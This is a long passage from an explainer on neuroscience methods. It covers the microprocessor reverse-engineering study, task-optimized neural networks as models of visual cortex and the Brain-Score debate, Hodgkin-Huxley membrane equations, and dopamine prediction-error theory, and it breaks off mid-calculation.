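In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer and colleagues welcome the result as evidence that recording and intervening are not enough, but object to how the study treated behaviour. The games ran for ten seconds with nobody playing. They argue that an engineer trying to copy the machine would first study the game itself, including how objects move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip meets the game's requirements. Jonas and Kording had already explained in their paper that nobody played because the simulation was too slow to play for long and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

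Studying the game would have helped to explain the program, but perhaps not the chip. A different processor could run a version of Donkey Kong that looks the same, so researchers cannot tell from the movements on the screen what registers the chip has. They would also have needed to vary the program.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes working up from small groups of transistors. An experimenter would set the inputs of a few transistors and observe the outputs to identify the gates, then do the same for larger circuits. This could work well on a chip. A gate with two inputs has four input combinations to test, and a one-bit adder has eight. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and an incoming carry has 2¹⁷ = 131,072, few enough for a simulation to try them all.

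But the experimenter first has to know which transistors make up the adder and which wires lead into it. Benster acknowledges that this would be much harder in the brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy.

Kording made several suggestions of the same kind in the slides for a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* Lesions might work if researchers controlled which instructions the chip was carrying out. Tuning might work if they ran many programs and related each transistor's activity to instructions instead of pixels. Kording wrote "No idea!" about rhythms and Granger causality.

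### How far the result reaches

Jonas and Kording applied seven standard methods to complete recordings of one chip running three games. The methods did not reveal how the chip's transistors form gates, adders and registers. Complete data about a system's parts are therefore not enough to understand it if researchers analyse them only with these methods. Jonas and Kording draw a broader conclusion than their experiment supports, that current methods may not produce a meaningful understanding of neural systems, "regardless of the amount of data".

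The data were complete only in that they included every transistor. They covered very little of what the chip can do, and the dimensionality analysis used only the start of each game. Kording says in his slides that this method would need far more data from far more varied states to be meaningful. Given that and Gao and Ganguli's work on task complexity, more varied recordings might have helped. Medical Xpress (2017) notes that Jonas and Kording did not try every method neuroscientists use.

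The test also wasn't blind, because Jonas and Kording already knew how the microprocessor worked. Neuroscientists normally use the results of one analysis to design the next experiment, but Jonas and Kording did not. A team that had never heard of computers might have noticed the clock signal, stopped the clock to see what happened, and continued from there, but the study does not show how far such a team would get.

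*The Giant Hippocampus (2026)* attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures play which roles. This fits the view that neuroscience is short of concepts, and Jonas and Kording agree that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. But they also blame the choice of experiments and methods of analysis. Their study can't show which of these mattered most, because they never repeated it with a theory to guide the search.

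The result counts against relying on data alone, but not against collecting more. The simulation would have been impossible without the chip's wiring diagram. On Reddit, Jonas said that neuroscience still needs large, authoritative datasets, and that anatomical maps could help researchers choose among existing theories of the senses and movement.

### Testing methods where the answer is known

The study's most practical proposal is to test neuroscience methods on artificial systems that people already understand. Researchers can then measure how often a method is right by comparing its results with the known correct account, or ground truth. A method that fails on a chip might still work on a brain, but its users should be able to explain why. Methods could also succeed on the chip and fail on a brain, and Jonas and Kording warn against fitting them too closely to one test system. Researchers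 can also use AI networks built to carry out known algorithms as test systems.

Several later papers have taken up parts of the challenge. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) tries to define success more precisely, in response to Lazebnik and the microprocessor study. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* applies engineering methods to the fly's compass, which has fewer than 100 neurons. The author worked out the circuit's effective layout, then used a computer to find connection strengths that would make it behave as a ring attractor. This produced a working account, but the author already knew what the circuit did and had a theory of how it might do it.

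*Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) returns to the 6502. It disturbs the chip's transistors to measure how each affects the others, then uses these known effects to train and test a program that infers causes from recordings alone. The effect of disturbing one transistor changed over time, which makes the task harder than finding a fixed set of connections. Even a perfect program of this kind would only list which transistors affect which, and someone would still have to work out which groups of transistors form adders.

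*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) deals more directly with the hierarchy. It uses three simulations of the 6502, one built from transistors, one from logic gates and one from the instructions that programmers use. All three track the same registers, so researchers can compare what happens in each and check whether a mathematical measure correctly shows that a simpler description matches a more detailed one. Recognizing a match is easier than finding the simpler description, which people had done by hand for the gates.

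## Does a network that predicts neural responses explain them?

Jonas and Kording's seven methods all start from recordings and work towards an explanation. Another approach starts from a brain area's function. Researchers train an artificial network to perform the same function, then compare its internal activity with the brain's. These task-optimized networks have become standard models of the visual system, but neuroscientists disagree about whether they explain how it works.

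### How researchers compare a network with a brain

Most of this research concerns object recognition. In monkeys and people, visual signals pass through a series of areas in the cortex, beginning with V1 at the back of the brain. A middle area, V4, supplies most of the cortical input to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), whose activity indicates what object the animal is looking at.

Researchers usually start with a network trained to name objects in photographs, often from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. They show the same new images to the network and to a monkey, and record the monkey's neurons with electrodes. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so they predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, much like the readout in the foundation model of the mouse visual cortex. They choose the weights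 that best fit the neuron's responses to some of the images, then test the prediction on the rest. They repeat this for each layer and keep the layer that predicts best. Only the weights in this sum are fitted to neural data, and the rest of the network comes from learning to name objects.

The score also needs a correction for noise, as it did for the mouse model. Suppose the correlation between predicted and measured responses is 0.5. By comparing responses to repeated images, the researchers estimate that the data have a reliability of 0.64, which means that 64% of the variation comes from the images and the rest is noise. Even a perfect model would then reach a correlation of only

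√0.64 = 0.8

The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, here 0.8. Dividing the network's correlation of 0.5 by this ceiling gives a corrected score of 0.625. Squaring that score gives 0.39, so the network accounts for about 39% of the variation that any model could explain. The corrected score depends on the reliability estimate. If the reliability were 0.81 instead of 0.64, the ceiling would be 0.9 and the score only 0.56.

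### Networks that recognize objects also predict neurons

Yamins, Hong and colleagues established the approach in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects on unrelated backgrounds. They then ran the images through thousands of simple networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers. Networks that recognized objects better tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.78 among those the team had optimized for recognition. The best of these predicted IT as accurately as networks the team had optimized to predict IT directly.

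The team then built a larger network, using different objects and backgrounds from those the monkeys saw. It recognized objects about as well as people do. Its top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variation at the typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below matched V4 best, accounting for 51.7% there, although the team had not trained any layer to resemble V4.

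Yamins and colleagues also compared the network with a hypothetical model that was given every object's category but had no layers for computing it. This model predicted IT responses less well than the network did and explained almost nothing in V4. They concluded that the need to recognize objects and the layered structure of the visual system had together shaped its neurons.

In 2019, Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, which adds a learning rule to the task and the architecture. On this view, an IT neuron responds as it does because a network with that architecture, learning by that rule, would develop such responses if it had to recognize objects. The explanation doesn't need to describe what each neuron detects, so it can be short even if the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording thought this kind of theory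 was possible for a brain that resembles Go. The explanation would also meet the strict definition of a theory if researchers could derive many separate observations from the task, the architecture and the learning rule.

### Brain-Score and images that control neurons

In 2018, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues turned the comparison into a public competition called *Brain-Score*. Anyone can submit a network, and the website ranks it by how well it predicts neural recordings and behaviour that its developers have not seen. The ranking rests on the assumption that the networks that function most like the brain will also have the mechanisms most like the brain's. In a 2020 paper, Schrimpf and co-authors describe each network as a hypothesis that experiments can falsify. They do not require the hypothesis to be simple or immediately explainable, because they see no reason why an accurate account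 of the brain should be either.

A network can also be used to control neural responses, which is a harder test than predicting responses to new photographs. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo fitted a network to sites in V4, then used it to search for images that should excite a chosen site most, much as in an inception loop. When they showed these images to monkeys, many of the sites fired more than they did for any natural image. They also tried to excite one site while keeping others quiet, and partly succeeded even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the scene.

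These images looked nothing like the photographs the network had learned from, so the network had learned more than which features usually occur together in photographs. But the team needed only accurate predictions to control the neurons. DiCarlo told Neuroscience News that the models were already useful for this, whether or not anyone understood how they worked.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

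The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the most detailed case against these models in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They object that Brain-Score gives each network a total score over many varied images without testing which properties matter. Psychologists usually change one property at a time. For example, if they give a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, people still call it a cat, while many networks call it an elephant. Brain-Score includes data from experiments of this kind, but it averages over the conditions, so a high score does not show whether a network relies on shape or texture.

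Bowers and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs. The position of each patch indicated the object's category, and a network learned to classify the photographs by the patch instead of the object. The researchers then compared the network with monkey IT by checking whether pairs of images that produced similar activity in one also did so in the other. With some placements of the patches, the network scored as high as networks trained on ordinary photographs. The experiment shows that a network can score high even when its way of recognizing objects is nothing like the monkeys'. It doesn't show that ordinary networks get their scores this way, because the researchers chose those placements to mirror the monkeys' data.

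The rankings were also based on little data. In 2022, Brain-Score's tests of IT relied on three monkeys. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings, with a score of 0.783, and below 110th on another, with a score of 0.245.

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues replied in *Let's move forward* (2023) that the critics had not produced a better model. They wanted all models to take real images as input and be evaluated on the same public tests, and they objected to building a separate model for each laboratory finding. They also planned to add more comparisons with human behaviour to Brain-Score, which would answer part of the criticism. Other defenders pointed out that a difference between people and current networks may disappear in later ones.

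In their answer, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon neural networks. They argue that a model limited to line drawings can still explain something about vision, such as why people are sensitive to how an object's parts fit together. Both sides now agree that psychological experiments should help test the networks, but they disagree about whether a model that cannot process photographs should be included in the comparison.

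Critics still find such experiments too rare. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses one in which a network at first seemed to classify objects as people do. When the experimenters swapped the vertical positions of the same parts, people changed their answers but the network did not. The article also reports the critics' argument that reviewers and journals reward researchers for finding similarities between networks and people.

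### Different networks with similar scores

Changing a network's task or architecture often makes little difference to how well it predicts neural responses, though it should make the predictions worse if the task and architecture explain those responses. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that nine networks with different designs all predicted activity in human IT well after training and fitting. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* compared 224 networks and found that many with different designs and tasks predicted brain responses almost equally well. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognize anything, often make fairly good predictions.

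The weighted sum may be part of the reason. Suppose one network has two units with activations A and B, while another has units that calculate A + B and A − B. If a neuron's response is 3A + B, both networks can predict it perfectly, because

3A + B = 2(A + B) + (A − B)

If a weighted sum can undo a difference between two networks, the fitting step therefore hides that difference. This flexibility helps researchers find out whether the information is present, but it makes the score a poor way to choose between mechanisms.

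Chen and Bonner offer a more favourable interpretation in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025). They compared networks with different designs, tasks and training images, and found that the networks share certain patterns in how they represent pictures. These shared patterns were also the ones that best matched human brain scans. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Different networks may score alike because they have all learned something that any good visual system needs. This would be an interesting discovery about vision, but it weakens the argument that a high score supports a particular task or architecture.

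In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues looked for a test that could distinguish among networks. They compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. With the usual weighted sum, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so this test could hardly distinguish among them any more.

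Höfling and colleagues' new test compares how well a network layer and a real brain area predict activity across several brain areas. Suppose one person's V1 activity predicts V1, V4 and a later area in another person with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A network layer with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 would match the V1 score but not the profile across all three areas. The researchers found that brain profiles were very similar from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks with equal scores on a single area could differ sharply on the new test.

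Architecture may also matter less than the 2014 result suggested. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023), St-Yves, Allen and colleagues trained networks directly on brain scans instead of on a task. A network with separate branches for four visual areas accurately predicted activity in all four without computing each area's activity from that of the area before it. The real areas feed into one another, so accurate prediction did not reveal even this basic fact.

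### Better recognition, worse prediction

The link that Yamins and colleagues found between recognition and prediction also no longer holds. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues tested 135 networks on IT recordings from two monkeys. Beyond a certain point, networks better at ImageNet were worse at predicting the neurons' responses. A network that recognized 84.9% of the images predicted the responses no better than one that recognized 74.3%.

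In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre put the turning point on one Brain-Score test at about 70% accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half the neural variation. They suggest that the newer networks succeed by using different cues than people do. In an online game, people marked the parts of pictures they considered most useful for recognizing the object. The most accurate networks relied more on other features, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

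This explanation led to a remedy. The researchers trained networks to reduce two kinds of error together:

total error = recognition error + λ × (difference from the parts people marked)

The number λ sets how much the second kind counts. Networks trained this way predicted IT responses better than any others in the 2023 study. The monkey recordings came from areas selective for faces and used only 14 images per animal, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the result restores some support for the defenders' theory, because it suggests that naming the objects in internet photographs was the wrong task and that a more realistic one would work better.

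The learning rule may also need to change. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) reports that networks with better recognition match human behaviour more closely but do not predict responses in early visual areas any better. Training the layers separately, instead of adjusting them all to reduce one final error, produced the best predictions of V2 responses at the time.

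A much larger study found a plateau instead of a decline. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. In simplified form, a network's score S followed

S = E − A/X^α

where X is the amount of training and E, A and α are constants fitted to the data. As X grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the score levels off at E. Networks with different architectures ended up at similar levels. The two studies ask slightly different questions, because Linsley and colleagues sorted networks by how well they recognize objects and Gokce and colleagues by how much training they had. Neither supports the earlier hope that better AI would keep producing better models of the brain.

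Training the networks partly on neural data raised the scores moderately. The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the final weights, which does not change the network. A score therefore depends partly on how much neural data the researchers had.

### Images that match only for the network

A good model of vision should ignore the same differences between images that people ignore. For instance, a screen's mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both affect the eye in the same way. Scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

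They started with a natural image and recorded the activations it produced in one layer. Then they took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. From that layer on, the network processed both images in nearly the same way and gave them the same label. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should also recognize the object in the adjusted image.

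People could usually recognize what the images showed when the researchers had matched an early layer. When the researchers had matched one of the last layers, many of the images looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than guessing. Four of the first five networks tested ranked in the top 11 at the time for predicting neural responses, so the problem had not been apparent from their scores. Networks that recognize spoken words failed in the same way.

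The test was fairly lenient, since people only had to name the object, not find the two images indistinguishable. A model that has the right mechanism should also work on unusual images, even ones nobody sees outside a laboratory. Feather and colleagues made the metamers more recognizable by changing how they trained or built the networks, though never as recognizable as natural images.

When people could not recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what each network ignores is therefore specific to that network. This fits Chen and Bonner's finding that the patterns networks share are the ones that resemble the brain. It also suggests that researchers should be cautious about any feature they find in only one network.

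### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells seemed to be a particularly impressive success for task-optimized networks. In 2018, two groups trained networks to track an animal's position from its speed and direction. Some units developed repeating patterns of activity across the floor, similar to those of grid cells in rats. The researchers had not explicitly trained the networks to produce these patterns, so the task seemed to explain why grid cells exist.

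Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this explanation in 2022. They trained thousands of networks with different settings and found that most learned to track position without developing grid cells. Whether grids appeared depended on how the researchers represented position in the networks' target outputs. They appeared when each simulated place cell had a ring of reduced activity around its preferred spot, which real place cells generally lack, and when the researchers chose its width suitably. An abstract for a talk on the work, in World Wide's *Inductive Bias*, says that such choices influenced the results more than any fundamental truth about the brain's circuits or the task.

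Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that a theory they had published in 2019 already predicted when grids would appear. In that theory, hexagonal grids appear only if the answers a network is trained to give have roughly this centre-surround shape and its activity cannot fall below zero. They argued that the networks that failed did not meet one of these conditions, so the failures supported the theory.

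This reply defends the mathematics well, since the mathematics explains both the successes and the failures. It supports the original claim less well, because it confirms that tracking position is not enough to produce grid cells. The defenders still need to show that something in the brain supplies the other conditions. The dispute also shows how easily researchers can overestimate what a task explains when they report only the settings that worked.

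### Predictions that survive intervention

According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, a causal explanation must still predict correctly when someone intervenes in the system. Bowers and colleagues mention a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one. If the mechanical clock has a pendulum and someone shortens it by 1%, the clock will run about 0.5% fast, gaining roughly seven minutes a day, and the digital clock will no longer predict its time. Someone who knows that the time a pendulum takes to swing is proportional to the square root of its length can predict the change in advance.

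Brain-Score mostly compares the outputs of a network and a brain while both run undisturbed, which is also how one might test the digital clock. New images make the test harder, and the images Bashivan and colleagues designed make it harder still, but both change only the input, so they cannot show what would happen if someone silenced part of V4. This is why The Transmitter's article argues that high scores alone cannot provide a causal explanation.

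Some former defenders of the rankings have moved towards a similar position. Matthias Bethge signed the 2023 reply to Bowers and colleagues and was a senior author of the 2026 study by Höfling and colleagues. That study concludes that the usual scores may be good enough for choosing a network to predict neural activity, but that claiming a network computes as the brain does requires stronger evidence.

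Researchers have begun to collect such evidence by intervening in the brain. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation guided by a network can influence what a primate does in a visual task. To predict the effect of stimulating a given spot, researchers need a network whose units correspond to places in the cortex. Most networks trained to recognize objects have no such layout, even when they predict neural responses well.

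## Two theories that organized their data: the nerve impulse and dopamine

Neuroscience lacks a general theory, but it has a few successful narrower ones. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction and excitation in nerve*, explained how an axon produces and transmits a spike. To do this, they mainly needed a better instrument. In the 1990s, Read Montague, Peter Dayan, Terrence Sejnowski and Wolfram Schultz already had recordings of dopamine neurons and needed an idea to make sense of them. They explained the firing of many of these neurons as signaling errors in predicting reward. A third theory, efficient coding, deals with sensory neurons.

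### An axon wide enough to hold a wire

Squid escape danger by squirting water, and the muscles that do this receive their signals through unusually thick axons. One that Hodgkin and Huxley tested was about half a millimetre across, while most human axons are less than a hundredth as wide. A squid's axon is wide enough for a researcher to push a thin electrode along the inside and measure the voltage across the membrane directly.

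At rest, the inside of the axon is negative relative to the outside. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside and potassium ions inside, and both carry a positive charge. In 1939, Hodgkin and Huxley found that the inside briefly becomes positive during a spike. If the membrane let all ions through, the voltage across it would only fall to about zero, but sodium entering the axon could explain the positive voltage. According to *From Bernstein's rheotome to Neher‐Sakmann’s patch electrode. The action potential*, Hodgkin and Bernard Katz found after the war that the height of the spike changed with the sodium concentration outside, as this idea predicts.

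The sodium current was hard to measure because the current changes the voltage, and the voltage changes how easily ions cross the membrane. The voltage clamp breaks this loop. An amplifier compares the membrane's voltage with the value the experimenter has chosen and injects whatever current is needed to cancel the difference. While the voltage stays constant, the injected current equals the current that ions carry across the membrane.

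George Marmont began developing the clamp in Kenneth Cole's laboratory in the United States just after the war. When Hodgkin visited in 1948, he noticed that the recorded current started late, which did not fit Huxley's earlier simulations of the spike. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that the electronics were too slow. They built their own clamp, using what they had learned about feedback from wartime work on radar and naval gunnery.

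To separate the currents, Hodgkin and Huxley replaced the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, an ion that hardly crosses the membrane. Potassium carried most of the remaining current. They calculated the sodium current by comparing this current with the one in normal sea water. When they made the inside of the axon less negative, the membrane's conductance to sodium (how easily sodium crosses) rose quickly and then fell, even though the voltage stayed the same. Its conductance to potassium rose more slowly and stayed high.

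### The membrane equation

Hodgkin and Huxley wrote the total current as the sum of four parts:

I = C(dV/dt) + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Total current through each square centimetre of membrane |
| V | Voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value |
| C | Capacitance, or how much charge the membrane stores per unit of voltage |
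| dV/dt | How fast V is changing |
| g_K, g_Na | The highest possible conductance to potassium and to sodium |
| g_L | The small, constant conductance to other ions, which produces a "leak" |
| V_K, V_Na, V_L | The voltage at which each of the three ionic currents is zero |
| n, m, h | Numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time |

The first part is the current that charges the membrane, and the others are the potassium, sodium and leak currents. Each ionic current is a conductance multiplied by the difference between the membrane's voltage and the voltage at which that current would stop.

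To illustrate n⁴, Hodgkin and Huxley imagined that potassium can cross at a particular site only when four particles in the membrane are all in the right position. If each is in position with probability n, all four are with probability n⁴. Sodium can cross when three other particles are in position, with probability m³, and a blocking particle is out of the way, with probability h. The value of n changes according to

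dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α is the rate at which particles move into position and β the rate at which they move out. Both depend only on the voltage. The equations for m and h have the same form but different rates.

Raising n to the fourth power makes potassium conductance rise after a delay but fall without one, as it did in the recordings. It also makes the conductance very sensitive to voltage. In one axon, a 100-millivolt change roughly tripled n, from 0.315 to 0.953, and raised the conductance about 80-fold. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but Hodgkin and Huxley thought the improvement was not worth the extra complication.

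### Predicting a spike from experiments without spikes

Hodgkin and Huxley chose all the constants and rates to fit voltage-clamp recordings, in which the axon can't produce a normal spike because the amplifier holds its voltage steady. They then used the same constants and rates to calculate what would happen if the voltage were free to change.

The equations produced a spike. A small push towards positive voltage raises m, which lets in sodium. The sodium makes the inside of the neuron more positive, which raises m further. Within about a millisecond, h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. For a short time afterwards, h is still low and n still high, so a second push has little effect. This accounts for the refractory period, when a neuron can't fire again or can do so only weakly.

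Calculating the speed of a travelling spike was harder. Hodgkin and Huxley had to guess a speed and solve the equations in small steps. If the guess was too high or too low, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, and they started again with a better guess. The result depended on the axon's radius, internal resistance and capacitance, which they had measured on the same axon whose speed they used for comparison.

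| | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Change in voltage needed to start a spike | about 6 millivolts | about 8 millivolts |
| Conduction speed | 18.8 metres per second | 21.2 metres per second |
| Peak conductance (millisiemens per square centimetre) | 31 to 53 | about 40 |

The calculated speed was only 11% too low. The equations also correctly predicted that an axon can spike when an experimenter stops holding its inside at an unusually negative voltage. But the peaks of the calculated spikes were slightly too sharp, and too much potassium crossed the membrane during each spike, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain.

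These equations meet the strict definition of a theory, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the equations' success was no evidence for the particles they had imagined. They called the equations "an empirical description" of how the conductances change, and thought that very different equations would probably have worked equally well. Networks fitted to brain recordings raise the same problem, because a good fit doesn't show that the brain works the way the network does.

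### How the terms acquired a physical meaning

According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned ion channels in their 1952 papers. Researchers later established that ions cross the membrane through proteins with a pore that opens and closes. In 1976, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann used the patch clamp to record the current through single channels, which open and close at random. *Statistical field theory of the transmission of nerve impulses* describes a recording in which one channel carried about 6.6 trillionths of an ampere, or some 41 million ions per second. The smooth conductances in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation are therefore averages over very many channels, each open or closed at any moment.

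In 1998, Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues worked out the structure of a potassium channel, as *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* notes. The potassium channels that respond to voltage have four matching parts, each with a voltage sensor, which fits n⁴ well. But the sodium channel also has four such parts, so the three particles in m³ do not correspond to three pieces of protein. The blocking particle has a better counterpart, a part of the sodium channel that plugs the pore shortly after it opens.

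Hodgkin and Huxley also inferred how many electric charges move to open a sodium channel. At room temperature, the chance that a single charge has moved across the membrane can grow by a factor of at most about 2.7 for every 25 millivolts. Sodium conductance grew by that factor every 4 millivolts, so they estimated that about six charges must move together (25/4 ≈ 6). This movement should produce a small current, but Hodgkin and Huxley couldn't detect one. Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla measured it in 1973, and later experiments put the number of charges at roughly twice the original estimate. Researchers were still studying how channels sense voltage in 2022, when *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* was published.

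### What the equations leave unexplained

The equations explain how an axon fires and transmits a spike, but not what the spike contributes to an animal's behaviour. A neuron that signals a flash of light and one that moves a leg can fire by almost the same mechanism. Similarly, knowing how a transistor switches is little help in finding the adders in a microprocessor. Large simulations such as Blue Brain's are built on equations of this kind and have the same limit.

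Even for single neurons, the numbers in the equations have to change with the type of cell. Hodgkin and Huxley claimed only to describe the short-term behaviour of an isolated squid axon, but they suspected, correctly, that the basic mechanism was more general.

The voltage clamp was the main thing Hodgkin and Huxley had been missing. Cole and Marmont had a clamp first but did not arrive at this theory. Hodgkin and Huxley also had a specific idea to test, that sodium enters during the spike, and Huxley's simulations had helped them notice a fault in the American recordings. Their first idea about how sodium crosses the membrane was wrong. They had supposed that a negatively charged carrier ferries each ion across, which would have produced a large outward current before the inward one. The clamp showed no such current, so they gave up the carrier but kept the idea that sodium enters during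 the spike. Precise measurements from a modest number of axons were enough.

### Learning from surprise

The main ideas in the theory of dopamine came from psychology and computer science. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to expect an outcome after one cue, then added a second cue and kept the outcome the same. The rats learned little about the second cue, although it always came just before the outcome. This effect, which Kamin called blocking, suggested that animals learn when something surprises them, rather than whenever two events occur together.

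In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation. In simplified form, the change in the strength of a cue after each trial is

ΔV = α(r − V_total)

where r is the size of the reward, V_total is the combined prediction from all the cues present, and α sets the speed of learning. If a light already predicts a reward of 1, then V_total is 1 when a tone is added, the difference is zero, and the tone gains nothing.

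The equation treats a trial as a single event, so it does not represent when things happen within it. It also can't explain why a cue becomes attractive after an animal learns that it predicts another cue rather than the reward itself. In the 1980s, Rich Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Andrew Barto solved both problems with temporal-difference (TD) learning. They gave every moment, or state, a value V, which is the total reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. At each step, the learner calculates an error:

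δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received during the step, and V(now) and V(next) are the values of the current and next states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. The learner then adds αδ to V(now), so a good surprise raises the value of the state that came before it and a disappointment lowers it. In 1992, a program that learned this way played backgammon very well.

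### A cue followed by juice

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and juice worth 1 follows one step later, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The value before the light stays at about 0 because the animal can't tell when the light will come.

| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
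| After learning, without juice | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

After the first trial, the value of the light rises to 0.1. On the second trial, the error is 0.09 at the light and 0.9 at the juice. Over many trials, the error at the juice disappears and the error at the light grows to 0.9. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is negative when the juice was due.

Schultz had recorded the same pattern in monkeys. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fired a burst when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, the neurons fired the burst when the light came on and kept their usual rate when the juice came. If the juice did not come, they fired below that rate when it was due.

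Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski proposed in 1996 that dopamine neurons broadcast errors in predicting reward by firing above or below their normal rate. In *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague described how this theory matched recordings of the neurons. Dudhabhate and Costa report in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) that 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way.

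Schultz had published recordings of these neurons since 1986, and had reported in 1994 that their response to a reward depends on whether the monkey could predict it. Neuroscientists therefore still needed a concept, an equation to predict the size of the response at each moment and explain its purpose. Sutton and Barto had developed that equation without using recordings of dopamine neurons. It also addresses more of Marr's questions than the membrane equation does, because it specifies both the problem, predicting future reward, and the algorithm, correcting each prediction using the next one. Later experiments would have to show how neurons carry this out.

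### Testing the theory with light

Schultz's recordings showed a correlation. To test whether dopamine bursts cause learning, researchers needed to produce them artificially, which optogenetics made possible. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used Kamin's blocking procedure in rats. The first cue already predicted the reward, so the reward should have produced no error and the rats should have learned nothing about a second cue. When the experimenters activated dopamine neurons as the reward arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. Dudhabhate and Costa call this study an "instant classic" and cite other experiments in which briefly silencing the neurons had the effect of a disappointing outcome.

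One objection is that stimulating the neurons may have made the reward seem better. A better reward would be a surprise, so the rats could have learned about the second cue even if dopamine normally signals the reward's value rather than a prediction error. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a study that separated the two possibilities and found that dopamine drives learning by acting as a prediction error, not simply by changing how valuable the reward seems.

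Researchers have also begun to find out how neurons calculate the error. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes experiments in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. The team exposed mice to an odour and then stimulated their dopamine axons instead of giving them a real reward. The mice's D1 neurons, a type of cell in the striatum that receives dopamine, came to respond to the odour. When the team stimulated D1 neurons directly, the dopamine neurons fired in a burst, and then their firing dropped below its normal rate.

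If the activity of the D1 neurons represents value, a burst followed by delayed inhibition performs a subtraction. At any moment, a dopamine neuron receives excitation that reflects the present value and inhibition that reflects the value a moment earlier, and the difference is roughly V(next) − V(now). Untrained mice showed the same response, so the circuit seems able to calculate this difference before any learning. The experimenters measured only the animals' facial expressions, and Kauê Costa, who was not involved, said the result would be stronger if the stimulation also changed their choices.

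### A range of predictions instead of one

In the original theory, all dopamine neurons signal the same error. AI researchers later found that programs can learn better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards rather than just the average. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons do this too.

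Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice, equally often. A neuron that gives positive and negative errors equal weight will settle on a prediction of 5. One that gives positive errors four times the weight will settle where the two balance:

4 × (10 − V) = V

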